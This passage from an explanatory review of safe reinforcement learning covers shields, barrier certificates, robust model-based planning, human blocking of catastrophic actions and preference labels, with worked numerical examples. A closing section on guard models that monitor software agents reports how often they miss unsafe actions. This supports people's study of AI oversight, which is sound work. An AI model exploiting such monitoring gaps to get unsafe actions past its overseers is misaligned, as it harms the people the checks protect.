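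Suppose the designers initially know only that a burst to the left slows the robot by 3 to 7 centimetres per step. At a speed of 20 centimetres per step, the weakest braking gives a slide of $17 + 14 + 11 + 8 + 5 + 2 = 57$ centimetres, so the robot has to stay at least that far from the ledge. Braking tests in the middle narrow the range to between 4.5 and 5.5. The longest possible slide is then $15.5 + 11 + 6.5 + 2 = 35$ centimetres, so the robot may go 22 centimetres closer.

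The argument that an agent must sometimes fail does not apply to this approach, because the labels are graded and the designers specify in advance which states count as failures. However, someone must describe the unsafe region, or the program must be able to recognise an unsafe state when the model predicts one. The model must also be accurate near that region, where a careful robot has the least data.

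### Working backwards from the unsafe region

Anderson and colleagues proposed SPICE to answer their own objection. In each cycle, the agent runs ten episodes in the real environment, and the program fits a one-step model to all the steps recorded so far. The policy then trains for 70 episodes inside the model. In the real environment, a shield checks each action the agent proposes.

To check an action, the program first simplifies the model. Near the current state $x_0$ and the proposed action $u_0^*$, it uses a linear formula with a bounded error:

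$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + c + \Delta_t, \qquad \text{each entry of } \Delta_t \text{ between } -\varepsilon \text{ and } \varepsilon$$

It then calculates a *weakest precondition*, the loosest condition on an input that still guarantees some condition on the output. For a function that adds 1 to a number, the output is positive exactly when the input is above −1, so "above −1" is the weakest precondition for a positive output. In SPICE, the output is a future state and the condition is that this state is safe. Suppose a state $x$ is safe when $p^\top x + q \le 0$ for some known list of numbers $p$ and number $q$. Replacing $x_{t+1}$ with the formula above and assuming the worst possible error gives

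$$p^\top (A x_t + B u_t + c) + \varepsilon \lVert p \rVert_1 + q \le 0$$

where $\lVert p \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $p$. This is a linear condition on the earlier state and action. The program can therefore make the same replacement again, one step further back, until the only unknowns left are the planned actions. In the tests, SPICE started five steps ahead.

Finally, the program looks for a plan that satisfies all the conditions and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal:

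$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_4} \lVert u_0 - u_0^* \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=0}^{4} G_j u_j + h \le 0$$

The numbers in $G_j$ and $h$ come from the replacements. The problem is a *quadratic program*, which standard software solves quickly. The agent executes only $u_0$ and plans again at the next step. The later actions just show that a way out exists. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer makes a similar correction but looks only one step ahead.

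A safe region with corners needs several linear conditions to describe it, and an L-shaped one is a union of simpler pieces. To keep the calculation short, SPICE requires the whole five-step plan to stay inside a single piece, which rules out some safe plans. The loss is small if the pieces overlap, because the agent can enter the overlap under one plan and continue into the other piece under the next.

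Anderson and colleagues prove that if the probability that the model's error exceeds $\varepsilon$ is below $\delta_M$ at each step, the state after $i$ shielded steps, up to the horizon, is safe with probability at least $(1 - \delta_M)^i$. With $\delta_M = 0.01$, this bound is about 95% after five steps. The proof requires that the linear formula cover everything the model could predict within the horizon, and that a safe plan exist at every step, which excludes supercritical states.

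This method uses a description of the unsafe region and the assumption that the dynamics are close to linear over a few steps in place of the failures. But the agent has no model at first, so it runs its first ten episodes with a random policy and no shield.

### A speed limit two steps ahead

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a car whose speed $v$ must not exceed 1. An acceleration $a$ changes the speed by $0.1a$ per step, with an unpredictable error of at most 0.01. The car is travelling at 0.9, and the shield looks two steps ahead. If both errors are as bad as possible, the conditions are

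$$0.91 + 0.1a_0 \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.92 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 \le 1$$

or, more simply, $a_0 \le 0.9$ and $a_0 + a_1 \le 0.8$. The policy proposes $a_0 = 1$, which breaks the first condition. The published answer is that the shield returns 0.8.

That is correct only if the second acceleration cannot be negative. If the car can brake, it can use $a_0 = 0.9$ followed by $a_1 = -0.1$. Its worst-case speed is then exactly 1 after each step, so the plan is safe, and 0.9 is closer to the proposal than 0.8. Anderson and colleagues state no lower limit on acceleration, but they describe the safe region as a triangle, which fits a car that can only accelerate or coast.

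The discrepancy doesn't affect the method, but it shows how much the answer depends on the assumed escape maneuver. If the shield assumed brakes that the car didn't have, it would allow 0.9, and the speed could reach 1.01 a step later.

The example also shows why looking further ahead can make the safety check too strict. Without brakes, each extra step adds another worst-case error of 0.01, which lowers the highest allowed first acceleration by 0.1. That acceleration limit is 0.5 for five steps and 0 for ten. For eleven steps no plan qualifies, even though a coasting car would break the speed limit only if nearly every error pushed it the same way.

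In tests by Anderson and colleagues, agents with a horizon of one step easily reached states that had no safe action left. With very long horizons, violations rose again on several tasks because the accumulated error made the conditions impossible to satisfy. When that happens, SPICE must use a simple backup controller, which cannot always keep the agent safe.

### Ten tasks and two outliers

The tests covered ten simulated control tasks, including a pendulum, adaptive cruise control (acc) and robots that avoid obstacles. Anderson and colleagues trained on each task from nine random seeds and reported these violations during training:

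| Task | SPICE | Adapted neural critic | Constrained policy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| road-2d | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| noisy-road-2d | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| obstacle2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| car-racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| acc | 286 | 137 | 684 |
| road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noisy-road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
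| Geometric mean of the ratio to SPICE | 1 | 3.77 | 9.48 |

The neural critic's column is the relevant one for the objection. The critic had 3.77 times as many violations as SPICE by the geometric mean, which Anderson and colleagues report as a 73% reduction for SPICE. A geometric mean is a root of the product of the ratios, so one very large ratio can raise it a great deal. The ratio is about 398 on mountain-car (2,389 violations to 6) and 62 on obstacle. Over the other six tasks with any violations, the geometric mean is about 1.09, so the methods are almost equal there. If SPICE had committed 60 violations on mountain-car instead of 6, the overall figure would have been about 2.8.

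The critic had 8,181 violations in total and SPICE had 4,607, a reduction of 44%. Mountain-car accounts for two thirds of the difference. The critic had fewer violations than SPICE on three tasks (acc, car-racing and obstacle2), and fewer than half as many on acc.

Anderson and colleagues suggest two reasons for these three results: the linear formula can be too inaccurate, and a shield that calculates five steps ahead can miss a danger that a critic trained on long-term outcomes would predict. Both problems come from replacing a learned prediction with a calculation.

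The code for the original conservative critic was not available, so Anderson and colleagues put an adapted version into their own program in place of the SPICE shield. Everything else in the program stays the same, which makes the comparison of the two shields fairer. However, the adapted version keeps drawing actions until one passes, while the original takes the least risky of up to 100 draws, so the results are weak evidence about the original.

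The table supports the objection less strongly than the headline figure does. On mountain-car and obstacle, a learned model almost eliminated the failures that the critic needed, or at least incurred. On most of the other tasks it prevented few or none, and SPICE still had more than 1,000 violations on each of three tasks. In explaining the results, Anderson and colleagues also write that neural cost models need data from "several unsafe trajectories", a milder wording than "numerous".

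### A region the agent never leaves

Five steps of foresight are not enough for a danger that takes twenty steps to develop. A *barrier certificate* avoids the need to choose a horizon. It is a function $h$ that marks out a region of states, those with $h(s) \ge 0$, and it has to meet three requirements:

- The starting state is inside the region.
- No unsafe state is inside the region.
- From any state inside the region, the policy's next action leads to another state inside it.

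An agent that starts inside the region can then never fail. For the delivery robot, $h$ could be the distance to the ledge minus the stopping distance. Suppose the robot is 40 centimetres from the ledge and moving at 20 centimetres per step, and needs 30 centimetres to stop, so $h = 10$. If it brakes, it moves 15 centimetres in the next step. It is then 25 centimetres from the ledge and needs another 15 to stop, so $h$ is still 10. If it keeps its speed, it is then 20 centimetres from the ledge and still needs 30 to stop, so $h = -10$ and it has left the region.

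Engineers usually design such functions by hand from a known model. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, train a neural network to find one, together with the policy and the dynamics model. They build the first two requirements into the formula:

$$h(s) = 1 - \log\left(1 + e^{f(s) - f(s_0)}\right) - B(s)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $B$ is a function written by hand that is near 0 in safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. At $s_0$, the logarithm is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so $h$ is about 0.31 whatever the network has learned. In an unsafe state, $B$ alone makes $h$ negative.

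Training has to enforce the third requirement. Five dynamics networks each predict the next state, and a search program keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them towards points inside the region from which at least one network predicts that the agent will leave it. The program then adjusts $f$ to remove these errors. When the agent explores, it draws 100 noisy versions of its usual action and takes one that all five networks predict will keep it inside the region. If none qualifies, it takes the usual action, for which the certificate should hold. As the agent collects data, the five predictions move closer together and the region can grow.

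Luo and Ma tested this on four tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart, which have only two to four state variables. In three of them, the best policy stays close to the safety limit. In one of these, the agent gets more reward the further it swings the pole, but the pole must not swing past about 86 degrees. Over four runs per task, the method had no violations. Earlier methods, including Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic and Recovery RL, had up to several hundred, and even on the simplest pendulum task they had at least 80 unsafe episodes. These counts exclude any failures in the 40,000 offline steps given to the safety critic and Recovery RL.

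The zero also excludes any failures that occurred while training the starting policy, which the method assumes is safe but earns little reward. Luo and Ma got theirs from 100,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, checking the policy every 10,000 steps and keeping the first safe version. On the pendulum tasks an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so this took at least 500 episodes. If one in five had ended in failure, that would be at least 100 failures, more than the 80 above. For two tasks, the agent also started with a dynamics model trained on 500 safe runs of the starting policy with added noise.

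An engineer could write a safe controller for a pendulum by hand, and the count of zero violations would then be accurate. For a new walking robot, finding a safe starting policy is a large part of the problem. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee, because their search can miss a bad state and the five networks can all be wrong. They kept the tasks small because learning a sufficiently accurate model of a higher-dimensional system takes much more data. A version with a handcrafted certificate $h$ had many violations and earned little reward.

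### Planning for every plausible model

A learned model is most dangerous when a planner uses only its best estimate. Suppose the estimate from the braking tests is that the robot slows by 5.1 centimetres per step on average, with plausible values down to 4.2. The average gives a stopping distance of 29.4 centimetres, and the lower value gives 38. A planner that uses the average will drive the robot off the ledge if the lower value is correct.

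*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) has the agent consider every model that still fits the data. A policy counts as safe only if its expected total cost stays below a limit $d$ under the worst of these models. At first, the agent picks the safe policy that leads through the states where the model's predictions are least certain. Each episode rules out some models, so more policies count as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent starts to pursue reward. The first stage is needed because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that pursues only reward might never collect the data needed to show that policy is safe.

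The method needs at least one policy that the designers know to be safe at the start and a limit on how complicated the true dynamics can be. Under these and a few other assumptions, As and colleagues prove that with high probability every episode satisfies the constraint. They tested the method on a pendulum and a cart-pole, with Gaussian processes as dynamics models. The agent incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model incurred some but earned more reward in the end.

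Finding the worst of infinitely many models exactly is too hard, so the practical version uses an approximation. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues replace the search with a random sample. They draw $M$ possible models before training and require the policy to satisfy the constraint in each one. As new data arrive, they trim the parts of each model that no longer fit.

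For the robot, five draws might give braking rates of 4.2, 4.8, 5.1, 5.5 and 5.9 centimetres per step. The policy must be safe under all five, so it leaves at least 38 centimetres. If the true rate is 4.0, slightly below all five draws, the robot needs 40 centimetres. The method therefore adds a safety margin that depends on how close the nearest sample is to the true dynamics.

The number of samples that the proof requires is

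$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-n\left(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that no sample is close enough, $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the true dynamics may be from the designers' initial model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required closeness $\zeta$ gets stricter. With $\delta = 0.05$, $B = 2$ and $\phi(\zeta) = 3$, two state variables require about 66,000 models and four require about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. The proof therefore doesn't cover the program that runs on a real robot.

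In simulation, the method satisfied the constraint in every training episode on the pendulum and cart-pole, over five seeds. A version that enforced the constraint only on the average model violated it on both tasks.

Vignola and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. Its input had 45 dimensions, far more than in the barrier certificate tests. They measured safety by the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions and set a limit on that loss. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout, while a version that used only the average estimate lost more energy in collisions.

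There were only three seeds. The car's first model and policy came from a dataset of real drives, and the reported count excludes any collisions in that dataset. On the car, an ensemble of neural networks also replaced the Gaussian process, and the constraint applied to each member's cost estimate. The safest hardware result in this line of work therefore still relies on neural critics, combined with a learned model and old data.

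"Safe" means something weaker in both papers than in the barrier certificate tests, because the constraint limits only the expected cost of an episode. Vignola and colleagues do not address constraints that must hold in every state, which they leave to later work.

### Shields from a given model and from an estimated one

The safest way to avoid training failures is to build the shield from a complete and correct model. A program can then calculate the risk of every action before the agent takes its first step, so the shield needs no data. This requires knowing the whole model in advance, including the probability of every slip.

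The method Brorholt and colleagues described in August 2026 requires the same model but not its probabilities, which it estimates during training. The shield allows an action only if some way of continuing keeps the risk of failure over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows the actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. It recalculates these risks every 1,000 episodes.

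They compared the method with an agent without a shield and with one whose shield used the true probabilities. In the *gravity* environment, an agent collects more reward by passing closer to a gravity well that can pull it in. The results are averages over 100 runs:

| Final policy in the gravity environment | Chance of an unsafe episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| Shield from estimated probabilities | 3.9% | 8.27 |
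| Shield from the true probabilities | 4.5% | 19.86 |

After training, the agent with the estimated shield was as safe as the one with the true-model shield, but it earned less than half the reward. During training, the estimated shield led to about as many violations as the true one in most of the five environments. This is the best evidence here that partial knowledge can almost replace full knowledge, though the environments have at most 2,000 states.

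The result was worse in an environment where an aircraft has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's 5% target. The agent had found an imperfect route early and had more data about it than about other routes. This made the route look safer, so the shield kept the agent on it even though a safer one might have existed.

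To reduce this problem, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield and choose among all its actions on a random 5% of its steps, or about five steps in a 100-step episode. These steps supply data on actions that the shield would otherwise keep blocking. Training therefore still includes potentially unsafe interactions, but far fewer than without a shield.

Looking further ahead was also more useful here than in SPICE. In one environment, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, a safe one and one that offers more reward but gets riskier the further the agent travels. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the agent took the dangerous road and had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode. With a horizon of 100 steps, the chance was 0. Calculating with a list of states doesn't require a linear approximation, so the errors that limit SPICE over long horizons don't arise in the same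 way. In the gravity environment, however, doubling the horizon to 200 steps reduced the risk from 4.0% to 1.5% but also reduced the reward from 8.27 to 1.24.

### Dangers that show only in a picture

All these calculations need a state that a program can interpret, such as a position and a speed. A robot with only a camera needs a different kind of model, in which one network compresses recent images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a second network predicts how that list will change after each action. The agent can then plan using latent states, without predicting every pixel.

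As and colleagues used such a model to extend ActSafe to camera images. They trained several copies of the model and required the policy to be safe under the most pessimistic one. In their navigation tests, the agent broke its safety limit much less often than agents trained with earlier methods. In three harder tasks, where the agent was rewarded only at the goal, it broke the limit once.

All of this happened after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which nothing penalised unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep an agent safe with an untrained network and no other prior knowledge, and they argue that an operator could supervise this phase. The warm-up was less than 5% of all the data, so the full run had more than four million steps. But a collision in 1% of the warm-up steps would still have meant 2,000 collisions. For camera images, this early data replaces the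 known safe policy that the theory assumes.

A *latent safety filter* uses the same kind of model to check actions while the robot works. Nakamura and colleagues tested one with a robot arm and an open bag of sweets. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure, here a spilled bag. A reachability calculation then works backwards through the model to find the states from which the arm can no longer prevent a spill. The labels only have to identify the spill, because the calculation uses the model to find which tilts and speeds lead to one.

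Computing failures from a learned model reduces the number of real failures needed to learn the early warning signs, but the classifier still needs pictures of real spills, and the dynamics model needs records of them. A dynamics model trained only on careful lifts may predict that a tilted bag stays full, and the classifier will then find no spill in the predicted future.

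## Getting labels from people before the failure happens

A person watching the robot arm can tell that the bag is tipping too far before any sweets spill. If she stops the arm in time, the record contains the dangerous action and a label marking it as dangerous. Getting the label takes some of her attention but causes no damage. She may also know things that the sensors miss. For example, she can see which of the two platforms that look identical to the delivery robot has the drop.

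Getting labels before a failure works only if the person supervising the robot recognises the danger while the robot can still avoid it. The supervisor also has to see enough dangerous proposed actions to train a network, and a robot that already avoids danger proposes very few.

### Blocking by hand in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame while an agent learned to play an Atari game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent got a penalty instead of its usual reward. The program recorded every state and action, and whether the person had blocked the action. After about four and a half hours, a network trained on these records, called the *Blocker*, permanently took over from the person. The researchers suggest starting with a very low risk threshold, at which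 the Blocker also stops many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

Nothing in an Atari game does real harm, so the researchers chose certain events to count as failures. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. They chose only failures that a different action could still prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not qualify, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, a person cannot stop a delivery robot at full speed from going over a ledge if they wait until it is 10 centimetres away.

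The agents failed more than 10,000 times in each game without oversight, but with it they had no failures in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still means 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

An earlier, less successful Blocker for Road Runner worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent died almost as often as with no oversight, in situations that looked unlike the Blocker's training data. Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the network. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001. They can hardly have changed more than a small share of the labels in 20 minutes, so a few errors may have caused much of the failure, though a single retraining doesn't prove this.

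The Blocker has to stay on even after the agent has learned the game. In Pong, the trained agent still proposed a forbidden move about once in 80 episodes. It stopped doing so only when the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices, which suggests the kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. The same Blocker also protected agents with other designs, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, so one set of labels can serve many agents, at least for a simple danger like this.

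Human blocking answers Anderson and colleagues' objection only while the person is watching. During that time, the person reliably checks every step before it happens, so the steps are not potentially unsafe. When the network takes over, they become potentially unsafe again until someone has good evidence that the network is reliable.

### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

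$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of dangerous examples the network needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person sees for each dangerous one. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations, which gives about 4.4 hours of labeling.

The number 166 is low because the untrained agent kept trying the forbidden move. After 200,000 frames it had mostly stopped, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching without a break. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, and the estimated time to watch them was at least a year. Even at a tenth of a second per frame,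 the fastest Saunders and colleagues thought possible, 100 million frames would take about 350 eight-hour days.

A reckless agent therefore takes the least human time to learn from while a person is blocking its actions. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early in training, and calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar or dangerous states. They concluded that their version would not scale to other Atari games. Their figures are based on the learning algorithms of 2017. A network that needs fewer examples would reduce $N_{\text{cat}}$, but dangerous proposals would be just as rare.

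Later work gave more of the person's job to trained models. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a classifier of unsafe states, trained through human interaction, that hands control to a safe policy learned from demonstrations. *Parenting* combined human intervention with learning from people's preferences in small grid worlds. In robotics, RLIF labels the moment when a person takes over with a negative reward. *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that the operator in such systems usually still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and choose the correction. It trains a second agent to do these tasks alongside the robot's policy, with a person ready to take over if both go wrong.

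### Asking only where the answer is in doubt

Most frames in Pong were obviously harmless, so labelling them taught the network little. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) moved the questions to the breaks between episodes and limited them to doubtful cases. Their algorithm, SABRE, uses a *labelling oracle*, which can be a person, to label an action in a given state "safe" or "unsafe". The agent may ask only about states it has already observed, but it can ask about any action there, even one it has never tried. For example, the delivery robot can stop beside the ledge and later ask about a burst to the right without ever making one.

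SABRE starts with a family of rules, one of which correctly separates safe actions from unsafe ones. It asks whether particular actions are safe and discards every rule that contradicts an answer. If all the remaining rules classify an action the same way, SABRE doesn't need to ask about it.

For example, suppose a burst to the right carries the stationary robot 10, 20, 30 or some other multiple of ten up to 80 centimetres. The designers don't know which, so there are eight possible rules. Each says that the burst is safe if the ledge is further away than the robot will travel. The robot has already stopped at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 85 centimetres from the ledge. All eight rules call the burst unsafe at 5 centimetres and safe at 85, so neither position needs a question. The true distance is 30 centimetres, and the operator, who has handled such robots before, answers correctly:

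| Question: is the burst safe from here? | Rules that predict "safe" | Rules that predict "unsafe" | Answer | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cm | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | Safe | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| 25 cm | 10, 20 | 30, 40 | Unsafe | 30, 40 |
| 35 cm | 30 | 40 | Safe | 30 |

Three answers are enough to label all nine positions, and the robot never falls. SABRE is less selective. It queries every action whose safety is uncertain in a batch of new states, so it would make seven queries if all nine positions arrived together. Bennett and colleagues leave better selection to future work.

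SABRE also has to get the agent to the doubtful states safely. It rewards the agent for reaching them but allows only policies that are safe under every remaining rule, a restriction similar to Sridharan and Yoo's pessimistic set.

Bennett and colleagues prove that the agent never takes an unsafe action during training, not just that it is unlikely to. The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the family, that the designers know one policy that always acts safely, and that every answer is correct. The person must also label an action unsafe if it makes a later fall unavoidable, because even the safe policy can't rescue a robot that is already sliding off. The final policy is nearly optimal with high probability, but proving this also requires a reinforcement learning algorithm that can reliably optimise any reward, and limits on the complexity of the environment and the rules.

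A stricter standard for the final policy requires more driving but few extra labels. If the allowed shortfall in return drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound on episodes grows at least tenfold, while the bound on labels only doubles, apart from minor factors.

In a small simulated test with four available actions and five-step episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes. It queried labels for roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. That would be about 70 labels if "encountered" covers only the actions taken, or 280 if it covers all four actions in each state.

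A single wrong answer can break the guarantee. If the operator in the example calls the burst from 25 centimetres safe, the correct rule is eliminated and no later question can restore it. Only the rules for 10 and 20 centimetres remain. Both allow that burst, and the robot falls when it tries it.

The guarantee is also hard to extend to a neural predictor. The rules in the test were linear, so a standard calculation could find every case on which they disagreed. A large network can fit the same answers in so many ways that some of the fits would disagree about almost every new state. Measuring disagreement among several networks, as in Ju and colleagues' predictor, is a practical but less reliable substitute.

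### Videos of accidents that never happened

A learned dynamics model can provide the dangerous examples that a careful robot rarely produces. ReQueST, a method from 2020, uses such a model to generate videos of imagined behaviour for people to judge. It was first tested on two simple two-dimensional tasks, with a program as the judge. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it with people in a three-dimensional game, where an agent had to eat three apples on a platform without falling off.

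Twenty contractors first steered the agent around the platform, with instructions to explore widely but stay on it. They recorded 15,000 trajectories, about 10 million frames, in 160 person-hours. The dynamics model learned from these recordings and generated 500 imagined clips. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve rating how well the agent was doing at each moment, with the lowest value whenever it came too close to the edge. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the height of the curve from a single image. The program then searched for imagined clips that the reward model rated very high or low, and the contractor drew 200 more curves. Drawing all 700 curves took 10 person-hours, far less than steering the agent safely.

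The finished agent used both networks to plan its moves in the real game. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. With ReQueST, there were 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, so there must still have been at least 45, all of them mistakes by contractors during the recordings. When the researchers removed every recording with a fall and repeated the training, the agent was about as safe as before. It had learned to avoid the edge from people's judgements of near misses. It ate two apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

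The form of the labels made a large difference. When people marked moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple disappearing. The curves contained errors, which the researchers found by training a small model on all the curves and checking the ones it fitted worst. They corrected the mistakes and repeated this until they found no more.

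Rahtz and colleagues also point out that some dangers have no near misses. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go. The dynamics model also lost coherence over long sequences, so they could not use it to check the finished agent before running it in the real game. The contractors found the work monotonous and sometimes reported mild motion sickness.

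### One verdict for a whole trip

Judging every step is slow, so some researchers ask people to give a whole recorded trajectory a single label. This saves time, but it doesn't prevent the failures in the recording, because the agent has already acted.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask an evaluator to mark a segment of a trajectory as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. Every step in the segment then gets that label. With enough data, the network's estimate of the probability that a step is safe approaches

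$$\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. If the delivery robot falls on 60 of 100 crossings, its harmless first step gets a value of $40/100 = 0.4$. The method treats anything below 0.5 as unsafe, so it would penalise the robot for setting off. A truly unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so the errors are all on the cautious side, provided that the labels are correct and cover every step. Shorter segments reduce the error but need more labels.

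To avoid asking about familiar behaviour, the program shows the evaluator only trajectories with enough new states. The number of trajectories shown still hides large differences in the amount of work:

| Task | Trajectories shown | Segments per trajectory | Labels | Violations by the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 1 | 647 | 0.01% of steps |
| Point Circle | 890 | 1 | 890 | 1.9% of steps |
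| Walker2d | 4,170 | 1 | 4,170 | 0.05% of steps |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 7.9 million | Cost of 35.1, limit 40 |
| Car Goal | 3,867 | 1,000 | 3.9 million | Cost of 41.3, limit 40 |

In the two goal tasks, the agent touches small obstacles only briefly, so Chirra and colleagues used a separate label for every step. At 0.8 seconds per label, as in Pong, labeling Point Goal would take a person 73 days without a break. A person could mark long safe stretches at once, but that would still be a lot of work. In these experiments, a script generated all the labels from the true costs, so they contained no mistakes. The costs learned with a simple point-shaped agent worked about as well as the true costs for training a four-legged one, with no new labels.

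Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, try to find the steps that are responsible for a bad verdict. They assume that once a trajectory has become unacceptable, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable again. Their network gives each step a factor $\hat{P}_t$ between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the whole trajectory is acceptable:

$$\hat{P}(\text{acceptable}) = \prod_t \hat{P}_t$$

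Suppose a crossing has four steps with factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.2 and 0.95. The product is about 0.18, mostly because of the third step. Setting off occurs in both accepted and rejected crossings, so its factor should stay near 1. A person can help locate a violation by judging partial recordings. If a recording is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

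The program uses these factors as costs for training the policy, and it selects trajectories for labelling where the network is uncertain. Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks. It needed far fewer labels than a baseline with equally little information about the costs and limits, and it worked with noisy labels. Most labels came from the simulator's hidden costs, but the researchers also ran a small study with people. The researchers required only 90% of trajectories to be acceptable, so the rest could still be failures.

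### Language models as labellers

Software agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and operating websites, create a similar need for labels. Developers use *guard models* to check what these agents do, sometimes before an action takes effect. Language models now generate some of the labels.

*DreamGuard* (2026) takes its unsafe examples from agent runs recorded in four existing benchmarks. For each unsafe run, the label marks the earliest proposed action that would cause concrete harm. If a benchmark had no reliable labels for single steps, the researchers used the language model GPT-5.1 to suggest a label. Two people then reviewed the suggestion independently, and the researchers resolved any disagreement. The researchers excluded runs without a clear first dangerous step from the timing tests.

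Tests of language models as judges suggest that such a review is needed. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark of actions on a computer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48% of the unsafe actions, and 77% of its warnings were correct. If developers used its verdicts as training labels without review, then for every 100 unsafe actions, 52 would enter the data as safe, and about 14 harmless actions would enter as unsafe. Newer models may make fewer of these errors.

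Accuracy alone can hide such errors. *SafePred* (2026) compared four guard systems on recorded runs with known labels and found accuracies between 78.9% and 90.6%. The most accurate system wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps. Given that rate and its overall accuracy, it would have missed about 14% of the unsafe steps if half of all steps were unsafe, and more than half of them if only a tenth were.

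More detailed labels may help. Saunders and colleagues suggested recording why an action was catastrophic along with the label itself. *EMBGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act in physical spaces. Its guard model uses the camera image from before a proposed action to identify the hazard and the type of risk, so that the agent can propose a safer action.

Labels on actions can still miss harm that comes from failing to act. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) notes that guard models mostly look for forbidden actions, and it focuses on obligations that an agent leaves unfulfilled. If an agent moves medical records to a new server and never deletes the old copy, a person could label every step safe even though the missing deletion causes a privacy breach.

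## Counting the cost and checking a claim of safe training

Most methods that reduce a robot's falls during training shift part of the burden to a simulator, a set of staged crashes, or people who label the robot's actions. Counting only from the start of the main training run misses this burden, so checking a claim of safe training begins with listing everything that happened before that run.

### A full account of failures

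Anyone who runs a test, or reads about one, can build the account in four steps:

1. Define a failure and state whether it ends the episode. If a fallen robot lies on the floor for 50 steps, one program may record one failure and another may record 50.
2. List every batch of experience behind the finished system. This covers the offline data, the pretraining, the tuning runs that served to choose settings, and every seed of the main run (a repeat with different random numbers), including the seeds that went badly.
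3. For each batch, record the total steps, the failures, the human labels and the task performance in separate columns.
4. Note where each failure happened, because a simulated fall and a fall off a real platform don't belong in the same total.

For example, suppose two teams train delivery robots on real platforms. Method A trains its safety predictor on staged falls and then in a pretraining phase. Method B trains its predictor during the deliveries. Each main run takes 40,000 steps, and both teams use five seeds. The figures are invented:

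| Stage | Steps, A | Falls, A | Steps, B | Falls, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline data | 20,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretraining | 100,000 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuning | 480,000 | 120 | 80,000 | 120 |
| Main run, five seeds | 200,000 | 50 | 200,000 | 300 |
| Total | 800,000 | 620 | 280,000 | 420 |

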